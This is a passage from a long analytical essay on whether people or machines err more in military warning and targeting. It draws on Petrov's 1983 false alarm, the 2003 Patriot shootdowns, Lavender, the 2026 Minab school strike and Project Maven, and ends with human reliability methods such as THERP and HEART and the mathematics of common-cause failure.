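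Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that an American first strike would have involved a huge number of missiles, not five, because a small attack would have left the Soviet Union able to strike back. He also doubted the satellite system, and Podvig (2025) adds in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Petrov checked for visual confirmation of the launch before deciding. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, investigators eventually found that a satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds, and its software had classified the glare as rocket exhaust.

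Many accounts give a further reason for Petrov's judgement, that Soviet ground radars showed no missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that those radars would have picked up missiles only some minutes after the satellites did. The lack of radar detections was therefore very weak evidence when the alarm began and became reassuring only as time passed. In 1979, by contrast, the American officers had contrary readings within a minute. Petrov had to rely much more on what he knew about nuclear strategy, which makes his case the best example of the argument from context.

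The 30 checks probably all examined data from the same satellite. If so, the same glare would have passed every one of them, and their agreement was much weaker evidence of an attack than it seems. Engineers call this kind of shared fault a common-cause failure. Petrov's knowledge of how wars start did not come from the satellite, so it was not affected by the clouds.

It is less clear that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Podvig explains that Soviet procedure did not allow a launch on a satellite warning alone. An alarm had to pass through higher command centres to the General Staff, whose duty officer would have contacted the political leadership. The leaders could then have issued a preliminary command, which would have made it technically possible to transmit a launch order but was not itself an order to launch. After that, the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions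 on Soviet soil. There would have been none, because sunlit clouds had caused the alarm. Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but he was one of several safeguards.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people did not stop a machine's error when they had the chance. A Patriot battery is an air-defence unit with a radar, control station and missile launchers. Its software can label each object on the radar as friendly, unknown or hostile, using the object's location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a coded radio query, which friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically. In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it.

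On 23 March a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. Its transponder did not respond to the coded query. The Patriot software classified the fast, descending object as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew saw what appeared to be a missile coming at them. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their battery was still waiting for communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the air traffic. They fired and killed both men on board the jet.

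The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been very hard for people who thought they had seconds left to live. Arkin's point about self-preservation applies to operators at a console as much as to a soldier facing a doorway.

Ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 that the battery's software had labelled a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

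The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. The board blamed a series of human and machine failures that happened to coincide, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita. It found that Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures did not suit the war. The Army preferred to run the system automatically because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default.

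That makes sense against a barrage of missiles, but the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in Iraq while Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks. If all those flights had come within range of a battery, and the software had mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms for nine real attacks. Crews who knew how many friendly aircraft were flying had good reason to doubt any single warning, but the Army had given them little practice in doing so.

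John Hawley, an Army psychologist who spent much of his career on Patriot, studied the crews after the war. He concluded that supervising an automatic weapon is a demanding job for which the Army had hardly trained them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote similar criticism of training that relied on "rote drills" and of a culture of "trusting the system without question". Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged that trust. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack.

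The shootdowns support half of the argument from context. The software classified aircraft wrongly and with high confidence, when an air traffic controller with a flight schedule could have identified them. But the argument also depends on people noticing such errors, and the crews did not notice. Defenders of human judgement can reply that the crews never had a proper chance to exercise it, whereas the officers who recognised the false alarm of 1979 could check separate sensors, as could their colleagues at other command posts. This is a good reply, but it narrows the claim. Human judgement would then protect against absurd errors only when people have time, training and a second source of information.

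### Lavender

Israel used software called Lavender to pick out people as possible targets in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources said that an internal check had found about 10% of the identifications wrong, and that officers often spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one officer could approve the whole list in just over 200 hours.

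The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described its systems as tools for analysts, who had to check each target themselves.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later judged that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", citing a 2024 article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. They think Lavender's use reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before approving a target. Their remark is brief and appears in a paper on another subject. It weakens the claim about seconds but doesn't establish how long reviews took, and they offer no error rate of their own.

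The two accounts affect the argument from context differently. If officers had 20 seconds and checked only the target's sex, they had no chance to notice that a name made no sense. If commanders chose how certain an identification had to be, any excess of wrong names came partly from a threshold that people had set, like the looser setting on the classifier in the earlier example. In that case people exercised judgement and accepted the errors, and more human control would have spared civilians only if the people in control had wanted a stricter standard.

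### When disbelief is a good bet

Accident records make people look worse than they are, but stories about nuclear close calls make them look better, because the people who become famous, like Petrov, are those who correctly overruled a machine. The crew of the *Vincennes* also went against their instruments, and they shot down an airliner.

The warning crews also had plenty of practice in dismissing alarms. From January 1979 to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences about unusual signals, plus 147 about possible threats to North America. None of the signals came from an attack, so *b* in the formula for wrong flags was zero, and an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right each time.

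The officers of 1979 and 1980 were not merely lucky, because they checked the warnings and had good reasons for their judgement. But their record shows only that they could recognise a false alarm, since no real attack has ever tested whether they would have believed a true one. Hart and Goldwater worried about this, and asked whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. An enemy who knew that operators distrusted strange readings might send false data before attacking.

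Context can also make a false alarm more convincing. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He thought officials might have been jumpier and launched bombers. People who judge an alert by its context can dismiss a faulty chip's random numbers when war seems unlikely, but the same reasoning can lead them to see an attack in those numbers during a confrontation.

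Arkin's scenario fulfilment is therefore closely related to the judgement that people admire in Petrov, because in both a person uses expectations to decide which data to believe. Petrov expected a real attack to be enormous and doubted a report of five missiles. The crew of the *Vincennes* expected a fighter and disregarded a correct altitude reading. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 had better grounds for their judgement than either, because readings from working sensors supported it. Petrov had fewer such readings when the alarm began, and his expectation happened to be correct.

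## Two views that reject the choice between person and machine

Petrov could also have been wrong in 1983, but for a different reason than the satellite's software. Some analysts therefore think militaries should combine people and machines instead of choosing between them, so that each catches the other's errors. Others think the choice is irrelevant, because an organisation decides what information both receive and how long they have to assess it.

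### Errors that do not overlap

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon group that drafted the first version of its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. In *Centaur Warfighting* (2016) he called the choice between humans and automation a false one. The title refers to a form of chess in which a person and a computer play as a team called a centaur.

Scharre expects people and machines to be good at different things. Software calculates quickly, aims precisely and examines the thousandth image as thoroughly as the first. People notice when a situation has changed in a way nobody planned for. He would give each the tasks it does best and have the person also act as a fail-safe, stopping the machine when it goes wrong.

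His best example comes from NATO's air war over Kosovo. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E launched a missile at the reported position of a Serbian radar. The weapons officer steered the missile by watching the picture from a camera in its nose. Seconds before impact the picture sharpened and showed a church, so he flew the missile into an empty field. The missile worked and would have hit the spot it was aimed at, but the information about that spot was wrong, and the officer could tell because the camera gave him new evidence.

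Machines can fail in ways that no person would. Crootof retells Scharre's story of how DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, trained a system to recognise Marines and then had eight Marines try to get past it. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree. The system detected none of them. A human sentry would have noticed a moving box, but might have fallen asleep at night while the camera kept working.

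In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Scharre adds that different soldiers make different mistakes, while every copy of a program makes the same mistake in the same conditions. A person who can halt a weapon after its first wrong attack limits the damage from such common-cause failures.

The arithmetic behind the argument is short. If a machine proposes targets and a person approves them, a wrong attack requires an error from each:

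P(wrong attack) = P(machine errs) × P(person approves, given that the machine has erred).

In the earlier example a classifier raised 45 false alarms. An operator who catches four out of five of them lets 9 through. But suppose that 30 of the 45 result from an outdated map, and that the operator checks flags against the same map. Those 30 will look right to the operator, so even if he or she catches four out of five of the other 15, 33 wrong attacks go ahead. A careful operator who has only the machine's information may therefore add less protection than a careless one with a second source. The officer over Serbia and the American officers who dismissed the false alarm of 1979 had a second source.

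Speed also limits the partnership. A human partner is little help in a very fast game of chess, and Scharre accepted that the same is true of some defensive weapons. Chess programs have also improved so much that a person now has almost nothing to add. Identifying targets is much messier than chess, so people may remain useful there. Experiments with human-machine teams have had mixed results.

### Human judgement as policy

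The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve every shot, and American officials have said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. Scharre's reasoning is easier to see in the directive's design rules. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing, and switch functions on and off by clear procedures. These rules make sense if the operator's job includes noticing a fault and acting on it.

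The United States has promoted similar commitments abroad. Its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), which more than fifty states have endorsed, is not legally binding. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, judge its output in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration relies mainly on this training to keep people from simply agreeing with the machine. Government experts meeting in Geneva under a UN weapons convention have also written measures against automation bias into their draft text on autonomous weapons.

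China has not endorsed the declaration, but it uses much of the same language. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's account of the meeting included a call to keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but Voice of America reported that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

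The phrase "under human control" could describe both the officers of 1979, who checked the warning before dismissing it, and an officer who approves a name every 20 seconds.

### False comfort

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita object to treating a person's presence as a safeguard in itself. They argue that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents or errors, and that an organisation that assumes otherwise may neglect other ways to prevent them. A designer may accept more false alarms because an operator will review them. The operator may relax because the software has already filtered the list, and the commander may relax because an operator has checked it. The organisation can then believe it has three safeguards when it has perhaps one.

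They would still keep a human operator. They want standards for what users must understand about a system, consistent design across systems, and regular reviews of whether an organisation's rules suit its technology. To show how much those rules matter, they compare Patriot with Aegis, the air-defence system of the *Vincennes*. Both can fire automatically. The Army encouraged its crews to trust Patriot, while the Navy made commanders decide in advance how much Aegis could do by itself and expected crews to keep scrutinising it. Similar machines and operators can therefore be safer or more dangerous together, depending on which service trains the crew.

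This goes most of the way to the view that the organisation is what errs.

### Crootof's argument

In April 2026, eight weeks after the strike on the Iranian school, Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argued that it hardly mattered whether AI had played a part. She said the problem was the Pentagon's "deeply flawed decision-making process" for selecting targets.

Crootof thinks AI can do harm. Bad data produces bad targets, and software produces them faster and in greater numbers, and makes them seem authoritative. She also denies that keeping a human in the loop solves the problem, because combining people and machines creates new kinds of fault. In 2017, for example, a confusing navigation display led to an accident on the destroyer *John S. McCain* in which ten sailors died. She thinks good design can prevent most such faults, provided that the institution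 cares enough to pay for it.

According to Crootof, the Pentagon published a plan in August 2022 for reducing civilian harm, which included using AI tools to lower the risk. It then hired about 166 people across the department to carry out the plan. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, later scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. Crootof considers his decision a military mistake as well as an ethical one, since a missile that hits a school has not hit an enemy. She cites research showing that as special operations forces harmed fewer civilians, more of their missions succeeded.

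She also blames the law. Courts can punish soldiers who deliberately commit war crimes, but after an honest mistake, usually nobody is liable and the victims' families have no right to compensation. She proposes a new mechanism to compensate them, partly to give armed forces a reason to find out why accidents happen.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The strike that prompted her article came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. It destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The bombing had begun about an hour earlier, and parents were hurrying to fetch their children. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths.

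The school building had once been part of an Iranian naval base. According to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. By 2017, Google Earth showed an outdoor play area. The school may have kept some connection with the Revolutionary Guard's navy, but experts told the Post that its location did not make it a legitimate target.

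An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

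That official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering data by hand. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Some of its target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old when American forces were fighting there in the mid-2010s. In 2020, Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies. An automated replacement called MARS is years late.

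Every target in the database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either Central Command's own intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency. If someone who knows the process can't tell which office had to update the entry, the offices themselves may not have been sure. The same person said the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the staff.

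It is also unclear what the military thought the building was. One of the Post's sources said it was on the list as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and could not say whether the missile had hit the wrong building or the planners had confused the two.

Accounts of Maven's role differ. The Post reported that Maven suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied precise coordinates. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes a smaller role. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, told him that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The Minab base was a fixed site, probably on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the building was not already on a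 list.

Both accounts could be true. Maven may have taken an old entry, attached coordinates and a rank, and presented it to a planner as a recommendation for that day. It would then have introduced no new error, but it would have made a years-old database entry look like the product of a fresh analysis.

People had several chances to catch the mistake after that. Lawyers examine the target list, and a three-star commander or someone more senior usually approves it. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would also have checked the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has established whether they asked for this, and a reviewer who saw only the outdated entry had little reason to.

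Another procedure, target vetting, checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is optional, so a busy staff can easily get used to skipping it. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether the review included vetting.

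Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Three people who know the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the operation.

Crootof thinks that the schoolgirls died because the Pentagon had abandoned its work on civilian harm. The staffing cuts may explain why nobody caught the error in 2026, but they cannot explain how it got there. The analyst wrote the note in 2019, and the entry stayed wrong while the Pentagon employed those 166 people. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of Project Maven, described an older shortage to the Los Angeles Times. He said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

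The evidence from Minab supports Crootof's general view better than it supports her emphasis on Hegseth. Offices failed to share a note under several administrations, and the failure continued after their staff changed.

Her view also has a weakness. An organisation is involved in almost every military error, so blaming the organisation can become a claim that no case could disprove. At Minab, though, the claim is specific enough to check. If the cause was a database that nobody kept up to date, the same database should still list other schools, clinics and houses as barracks or depots.

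### Who blamed what, and when

Albergotti's article appeared on 18 March, when many people assumed that AI had chosen the school. He concluded that human analysts had either missed the changes in the satellite images or failed to put them in the database. He added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have prevented it. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings.

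The 2019 note supports one half of his account, because an analyst had seen the changes and the failure lay in what happened to the information next. Whether his confidence in AI is justified also depends on the software's sources. Software that searches the internet might have found the school, but a program reading only the official database would have repeated what was in it.

Bloomberg's September investigation cited officials who knew the findings of an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists the causes Bloomberg reported as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, adds staffing cuts to Bloomberg's list. Its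 headline is misleading because the inquiry, as Bloomberg described it, found several causes besides AI. Heavy reliance is also a fault in how people used the software, not in the software itself.

Palantir said in September that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. On 11 October its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that people jump to the idea of AI picking targets and that "that's not what's happening". *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that he described targeting as a process, not a choice made by AI. Sankar's description is compatible with Bloomberg's, because Maven could leave every choice to people and still encourage them to choose without looking at the underlying evidence.

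| Account | Date in 2026 | Sources | Main cause | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, in The Philadelphia Inquirer | March | More than a dozen unnamed people in the US and Israel | Probably outdated intelligence on the site | Maven suggested and ranked targets; its link to the school is unclear |
| Semafor, by Albergotti | 18 March | Former officials and unnamed people familiar with the campaign | Analysts missed the changes or did not record them | Not to blame |
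| Los Angeles Times, in The Decoder | After the first press reports | Shanahan and an unnamed former intelligence official, among others | A note in an unconnected tool and an old database | More AI might catch such errors |
| Bloomberg, in Chennamkulath | September | Officials familiar with the unreleased inquiry | Outdated intelligence, wrong classification, haste | Heavy reliance on it was one cause of several |
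| Palantir | September and October | The company | None offered | No evidence of a fault |

These accounts are less independent than they seem. Shanahan appears in the first three, and The Decoder reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency gave its response to Bloomberg, which suggests that the Los Angeles Times article and Bloomberg's reporting may overlap. Almost all the other sources are anonymous, and each has a current or former employer to protect. For example, officials in charge of the database might prefer to blame haste, while a software company would rather blame the database. But all the press accounts agree that the military's information about the site was probably out of date, and nobody has offered evidence that Maven misidentified a school as a base from imagery.

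### What is official

In March President Trump suggested, without evidence, that Iran might have fired the missile, although video had appeared to show a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, hitting a building near the school. The New York Times then reported that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault, possibly because of outdated targeting data. Admiral Cooper of Central Command later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. By late September the military had not formally accepted responsibility.

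The Pentagon opened a fuller investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The military delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report relayed by The Jerusalem Post in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 13 July, lawmakers called on the Pentagon to publish the investigation's results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had not yet done so.

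The delay matters for the argument about who errs because the public has no official account of which records the reviewers saw or how long they spent on them. Larry Lewis, whose research on civilian harm informed the case for machines, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides is not the biggest risk. He worries more about whether anyone checks the result afterwards, because a military that does not check can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He also said that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

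### More AI to check the intelligence

Central Command asked for changes to Maven after Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a news item that draws on Bloomberg, reports that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command has also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

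The arithmetic of Scharre's argument supports answering a report of over-reliance on AI with more AI, provided that the new checks use new information. A business listing or a recent photograph of a playground does not come from MIDB, so an error in MIDB will not affect it. A program could compare thousands of MIDB entries with such sources overnight, which no staff could do by hand. Lewis had proposed something close to this before the war.

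Two problems remain. Maven still cannot correct the official database, so an entry it flags today may reappear unchanged in the next plan unless someone edits it. Reviewers may also come to assume that Maven has cleared any target it has not flagged, which is how Skitka's errors of omission arise. In a place with few public records, Maven may give no warning only because there was nothing for it to find.

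Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, raised with O'Connor the broader concern that a single design flaw can have very large effects, because software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. Central Command now uses the same system to recommend targets and to check those recommendations for errors, so some flaws could affect both.

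### The same entry at the old pace

Separating human from machine error at Minab requires knowing whether reviewers working at the old pace would have caught the same wrong entry. If they would have missed it too, Maven added little except speed, and the error belongs to the people and offices that let the entry go out of date. If they would have caught it, the faster process removed a check that used to work.

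Sankar's figures give a rough idea of the difference in pace. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At eight hours a day and five days a week, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, or four hours per strike, compared with about 14 seconds for the new one. These are a vendor's figures, and they cover all the planning, including the choice of aircraft and weapons. They do not show how long anyone at Central Command spent checking what the school building was. Even so, an officer would have had some chance of opening a recent satellite image in an hour or two with a target, but not in 14 seconds.

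Suppose planners review 100 wrong entries like this one. At the new pace, they catch 10 and strike the other 90. If they would have caught 90 at the old pace, 80 of those strikes are due to haste. If they would have caught only 15, 5 are due to haste and 85 would have happened anyway.

The building's history points towards the lower figure. Staff reviewed it several times in the years after 2019, without the pressure of a war or a thousand targets to prepare, and left the entry in place each time. In 2015, the American military attacked a hospital in Kunduz without any help from Maven, even though it had the hospital's coordinates on file. But the staff's reviews of the building were routine, and no strike depended on them. People may look harder at a building they are about to destroy, and anyone who compared a new image with an old one could have seen the walls and the play area.

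The old pace would also have changed what was on the list. Fifty people with two weeks for each day's targets would have had to leave out many buildings, and a minor site on the edge of a naval base might not have been worth their time. In that case the children would be alive, though no one would have caught the error by noticing that the site was a school. Maven's speed, and the commanders who chose to use it, are most clearly responsible for this difference between the old pace and the new.

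The Pentagon could run the test. It has the old images, the 2019 note and presumably, after months of refreshing its targets, other entries that turned out to be wrong. It could mix these with correct entries and give them to targeting staff who had not seen them. Some teams would have four hours for each target and others a few minutes, and half of the teams at each pace would use Maven. If the slow teams found the errors with or without the software, the fault at Minab would lie mainly with the schedule. If the slow teams with Maven missed errors that the slow teams without it found, that would be evidence of automation bias. If no team found the errors at either pace, the Pentagon would need to fix the database first.

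## How instrument failure rates are compared with human error rates

Until someone runs a test like that, anyone comparing people with machines has to use figures that engineers and accident investigators collected for other purposes. Manufacturers publish failure rates for instruments, and safety engineers publish error probabilities for people. These figures measure different things, so comparing them directly can mislead.

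An instrument's failure rate counts breakdowns, either per hour of use or, for equipment that sits idle until someone needs it, per demand. A human error probability is the share of opportunities at which a person does a given task wrongly:

human error probability = errors ÷ opportunities.

Anyone who knows how many readings an operator takes in an hour can easily convert a failure rate per hour into a rate per opportunity. Deciding what to count as an error is harder. Misreading a dial counts as an operator's error, but a classifier can give a wrong label without failing, so its failure rate does not include wrong labels.

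### Error tables for people

Human error rates come from human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely people are to err at particular tasks. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the American nuclear regulator, trace it to the 1950s, when Sandia National Laboratories studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. Engineers wanted a human error rate that they could use in the same calculation as the failure rate of a valve. According to Simon French of Manchester Business School, early analysts treated people like any other component that could fail. Kelly and Boring point out that this analogy is limited because hardware fails most when it is new and again when it wears out, while a person's reliability goes up and down within a single day.

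The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann described it in a 1980 draft handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and later in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The analyst divides a job into small actions, looks up a nominal error probability for each, adjusts it for the conditions, and combines the results in a tree of possible sequences, including those in which somebody catches the error. Some of the draft's values follow.

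| Error | Probability |
|---|---|
| Misreading a digital display | 0.001 |
| Misreading a dial | 0.003 |
| Misreading a graph | 0.01 |
| Choosing the wrong one of several identical controls that differ only in their labels | 0.003 |
| Turning a control the wrong way when its design goes against strong habit | 0.05 |
| The same, under high stress | 0.5 |
| Not noticing that an instrument has jammed, when nothing signals it | 0.1 |

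Picking the wrong control is a hazard in cockpits. In October 2025, a student pilot in an OA-1K Skyraider II, a light attack aircraft, reached for the wrong fuel control, cut off the fuel and had to crash-land (Scanlon, 2026, *Pilot shut off fuel supply, leading to October 2025 Skyraider II crash*). Air force pilots use controls so often that even an error rate of three in 1,000 can lead to many mistakes.

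Other methods start from a nominal value and multiply it. SPAR-H, a simpler method that Kelly and Boring also teach, gives a person a 0.01 probability of misdiagnosing a problem under normal conditions. Barely adequate time multiplies this by 10 and extreme stress by 5, so the estimated probability under both is 0.5. Ample time multiplies it by 0.01, so the same person is estimated to be 1,000 times more likely to err with barely adequate time than with ample time.

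HEART, which the British consultant Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, works similarly but lets the analyst apply only part of a multiplier. If a condition can raise the error probability by at most *E*, and the analyst judges that a proportion *P* of its full effect is present, the nominal value is multiplied by

(*E* − 1)*P* + 1.

For example, suppose an operator reads a dial at 03:00 under moderate time pressure. HEART's multiplier for time pressure is 11, or 6 at half strength. The multiplier for the hour is 2.4, because people are least reliable at about 03:00 and most reliable at about 16:00. With THERP's value of 0.003 for a dial, the operator's error probability is 0.003 × 6 × 2.4, or about 4%. The multiplier is 17 for unfamiliarity with the task and 1.4 for boredom.

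Human error rates vary with the time available, so there is no single human rate to compare with a machine's. The error rates of an officer who has an afternoon to decide and an air-defence crew that has one minute differ far more than those of most competing classifiers.

The human error figures are also uncertain. Swain and Guttmann wrote that the probabilities in one worked example rested on judgement because no hard data existed, and that the order of magnitude mattered more than the exact value. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, reviewed about 25,000 papers and other sources and found only 180 papers with usable error data. They left 32 of HEART's 38 conditions unchanged, in some cases because nobody had published anything to contradict them. Williams was reviewing his own method, and his company partly funded the review.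 The methods agree fairly well on time pressure but less well on stress, for which HEART has a multiplier of 2 (1.3 before the review) and SPAR-H goes up to 5.

Swain and Guttmann sometimes relied on a direct test instead of the handbook's estimates. At one power station, the crew would have had about eight minutes after a large pipe break to switch the reactor's cooling to another supply. A curve in the handbook implied that an operator would have only a one-in-four chance of performing correctly by then. They called the curve speculative and instead asked the shift supervisor, whom the plant considered its best operator, to walk through the procedure. He barely finished in eight minutes, even without the distraction of a real emergency. They recommended clearer labels and a shorter procedure.

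Human reliability analysis is probably most useful for finding the weak step in a procedure. Its estimates are too rough to show whether a person or a machine is more reliable when their error rates differ by a factor of two or three.

### A ten-hour watch

A hypothetical example shows what goes wrong when people compare instrument failure rates directly with human error rates. An operator works at a console for ten hours and takes 200 readings from an instrument that breaks down once in 10,000 hours on average. The operator misreads 3 in every 1,000 readings, which is THERP's value for a dial. A classifier on the next screen labels 200 objects in the same ten hours. It never breaks down, but it mislabels 2 in every 100 objects.

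If breakdowns occur at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the chance of at least one in *t* hours is 1 − *e*^(−*λt*). If each of *n* readings has the same chance *p* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Event during the watch | Rate | Chance of at least one | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument breaks down | 1 in 10,000 hours | 0.1% | 0.001 |
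| Operator misreads | 3 in 1,000 readings | 45% | 0.6 |
| Operator misreads and nobody catches it | 3 in 10,000 readings | 6% | 0.06 |
| Classifier gives a wrong label | 2 in 100 objects | 98% | 4 |

The third row assumes that the operator or a colleague catches nine in ten misreadings. THERP gives the same rate for a checker with a written procedure, but people may catch fewer of their own slips.

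A fair comparison counts wrong decisions by the person and by the machine on the same cases. The first two rows seem to show that the machine is 450 times more reliable than the person, but they compare breakdowns with wrong readings. The last two seem to favour the operator because they compare reading a dial with recognising a vehicle, which is much harder.

The instrument looks less impressive when wrong readings are counted, because a jammed dial stays wrong, while an operator who misreads a dial usually gets the next reading right. If every breakdown is a jam that happens, on average, halfway through the watch, it spoils the remaining 100 readings. With THERP's one-in-ten chance that the operator does not notice, the instrument causes 0.001 × 0.1 × 100, or 0.01, wrong readings per watch. The operator causes 0.06 after checking, which is still more than the instrument, but only by a factor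 of six.

A machine can also make a disastrous error while doing exactly what its designers intended. Kevin Williams's 2004 review for the Federal Aviation Administration, *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, describes the loss of a Navy Fire Scout drone helicopter in November 2000. Ground handling had damaged its antennas, so its radar altimeter showed 2 feet when the aircraft was hovering at 500 feet. When commanded to land, it descended 2 feet, calculated that it had reached the ground and shut down its engine. A count of software failures would leave out this crash because the antennas had failed, not the guidance software.

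### Common-cause failure

An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are distributed over time. If 100 people at separate posts each classify one object a day, working independently and with a 2% chance of error, they make two errors a day on average. They make ten or more on fewer than one day in 20,000.

The second army has a copy of the same program at every post. On 98 days in 100, every copy is right. On the other two days, snow covers the ground and all 100 copies are wrong, because the program's training images included no snow. The average is still two errors a day, but each snowy day has 100. Scharre warned about this kind of common-cause failure.

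Real systems fall between these extremes. If *ρ* is the correlation between errors at any two posts, the standard deviation of the daily number of errors is

√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

With 100 posts and a 2% error rate, the standard deviation of the number of errors is 1.4 when the correlation between errors at different posts, *ρ*, is 0, and 14 when *ρ* is 1. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it from 1.4 to 4.6. Buying a second program reduces the correlation only if its makers trained it on different data. The Patriot crews of 2003 had this problem, because a rule that misclassified one friendly jet as a missile could cause the same error at any battery running it.

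People are less independent than the first army suggests. Swain and Guttmann reworked an earlier estimate of the chance that three control-room operators would all miss a falling water level and fail to prepare for the next step. Treating the three as independent had given 1 in 10,000. The new estimate allowed for the fact that colleagues defer to each other and work from the same cues. If one person has failed, and a second would fail alone with probability *p*, THERP raises the second person's probability to

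(1 + 6*p*) ÷ 7 for moderate dependence, or (1 + *p*) ÷ 2 for high dependence.

A checker who would miss one error in ten when working independently misses more than half when highly dependent on the person being checked. For the three operators, the estimate rose to about 3 in 1,000, some thirty times the original. Swain and Guttmann assume no benefit from a third checker on a routine task.

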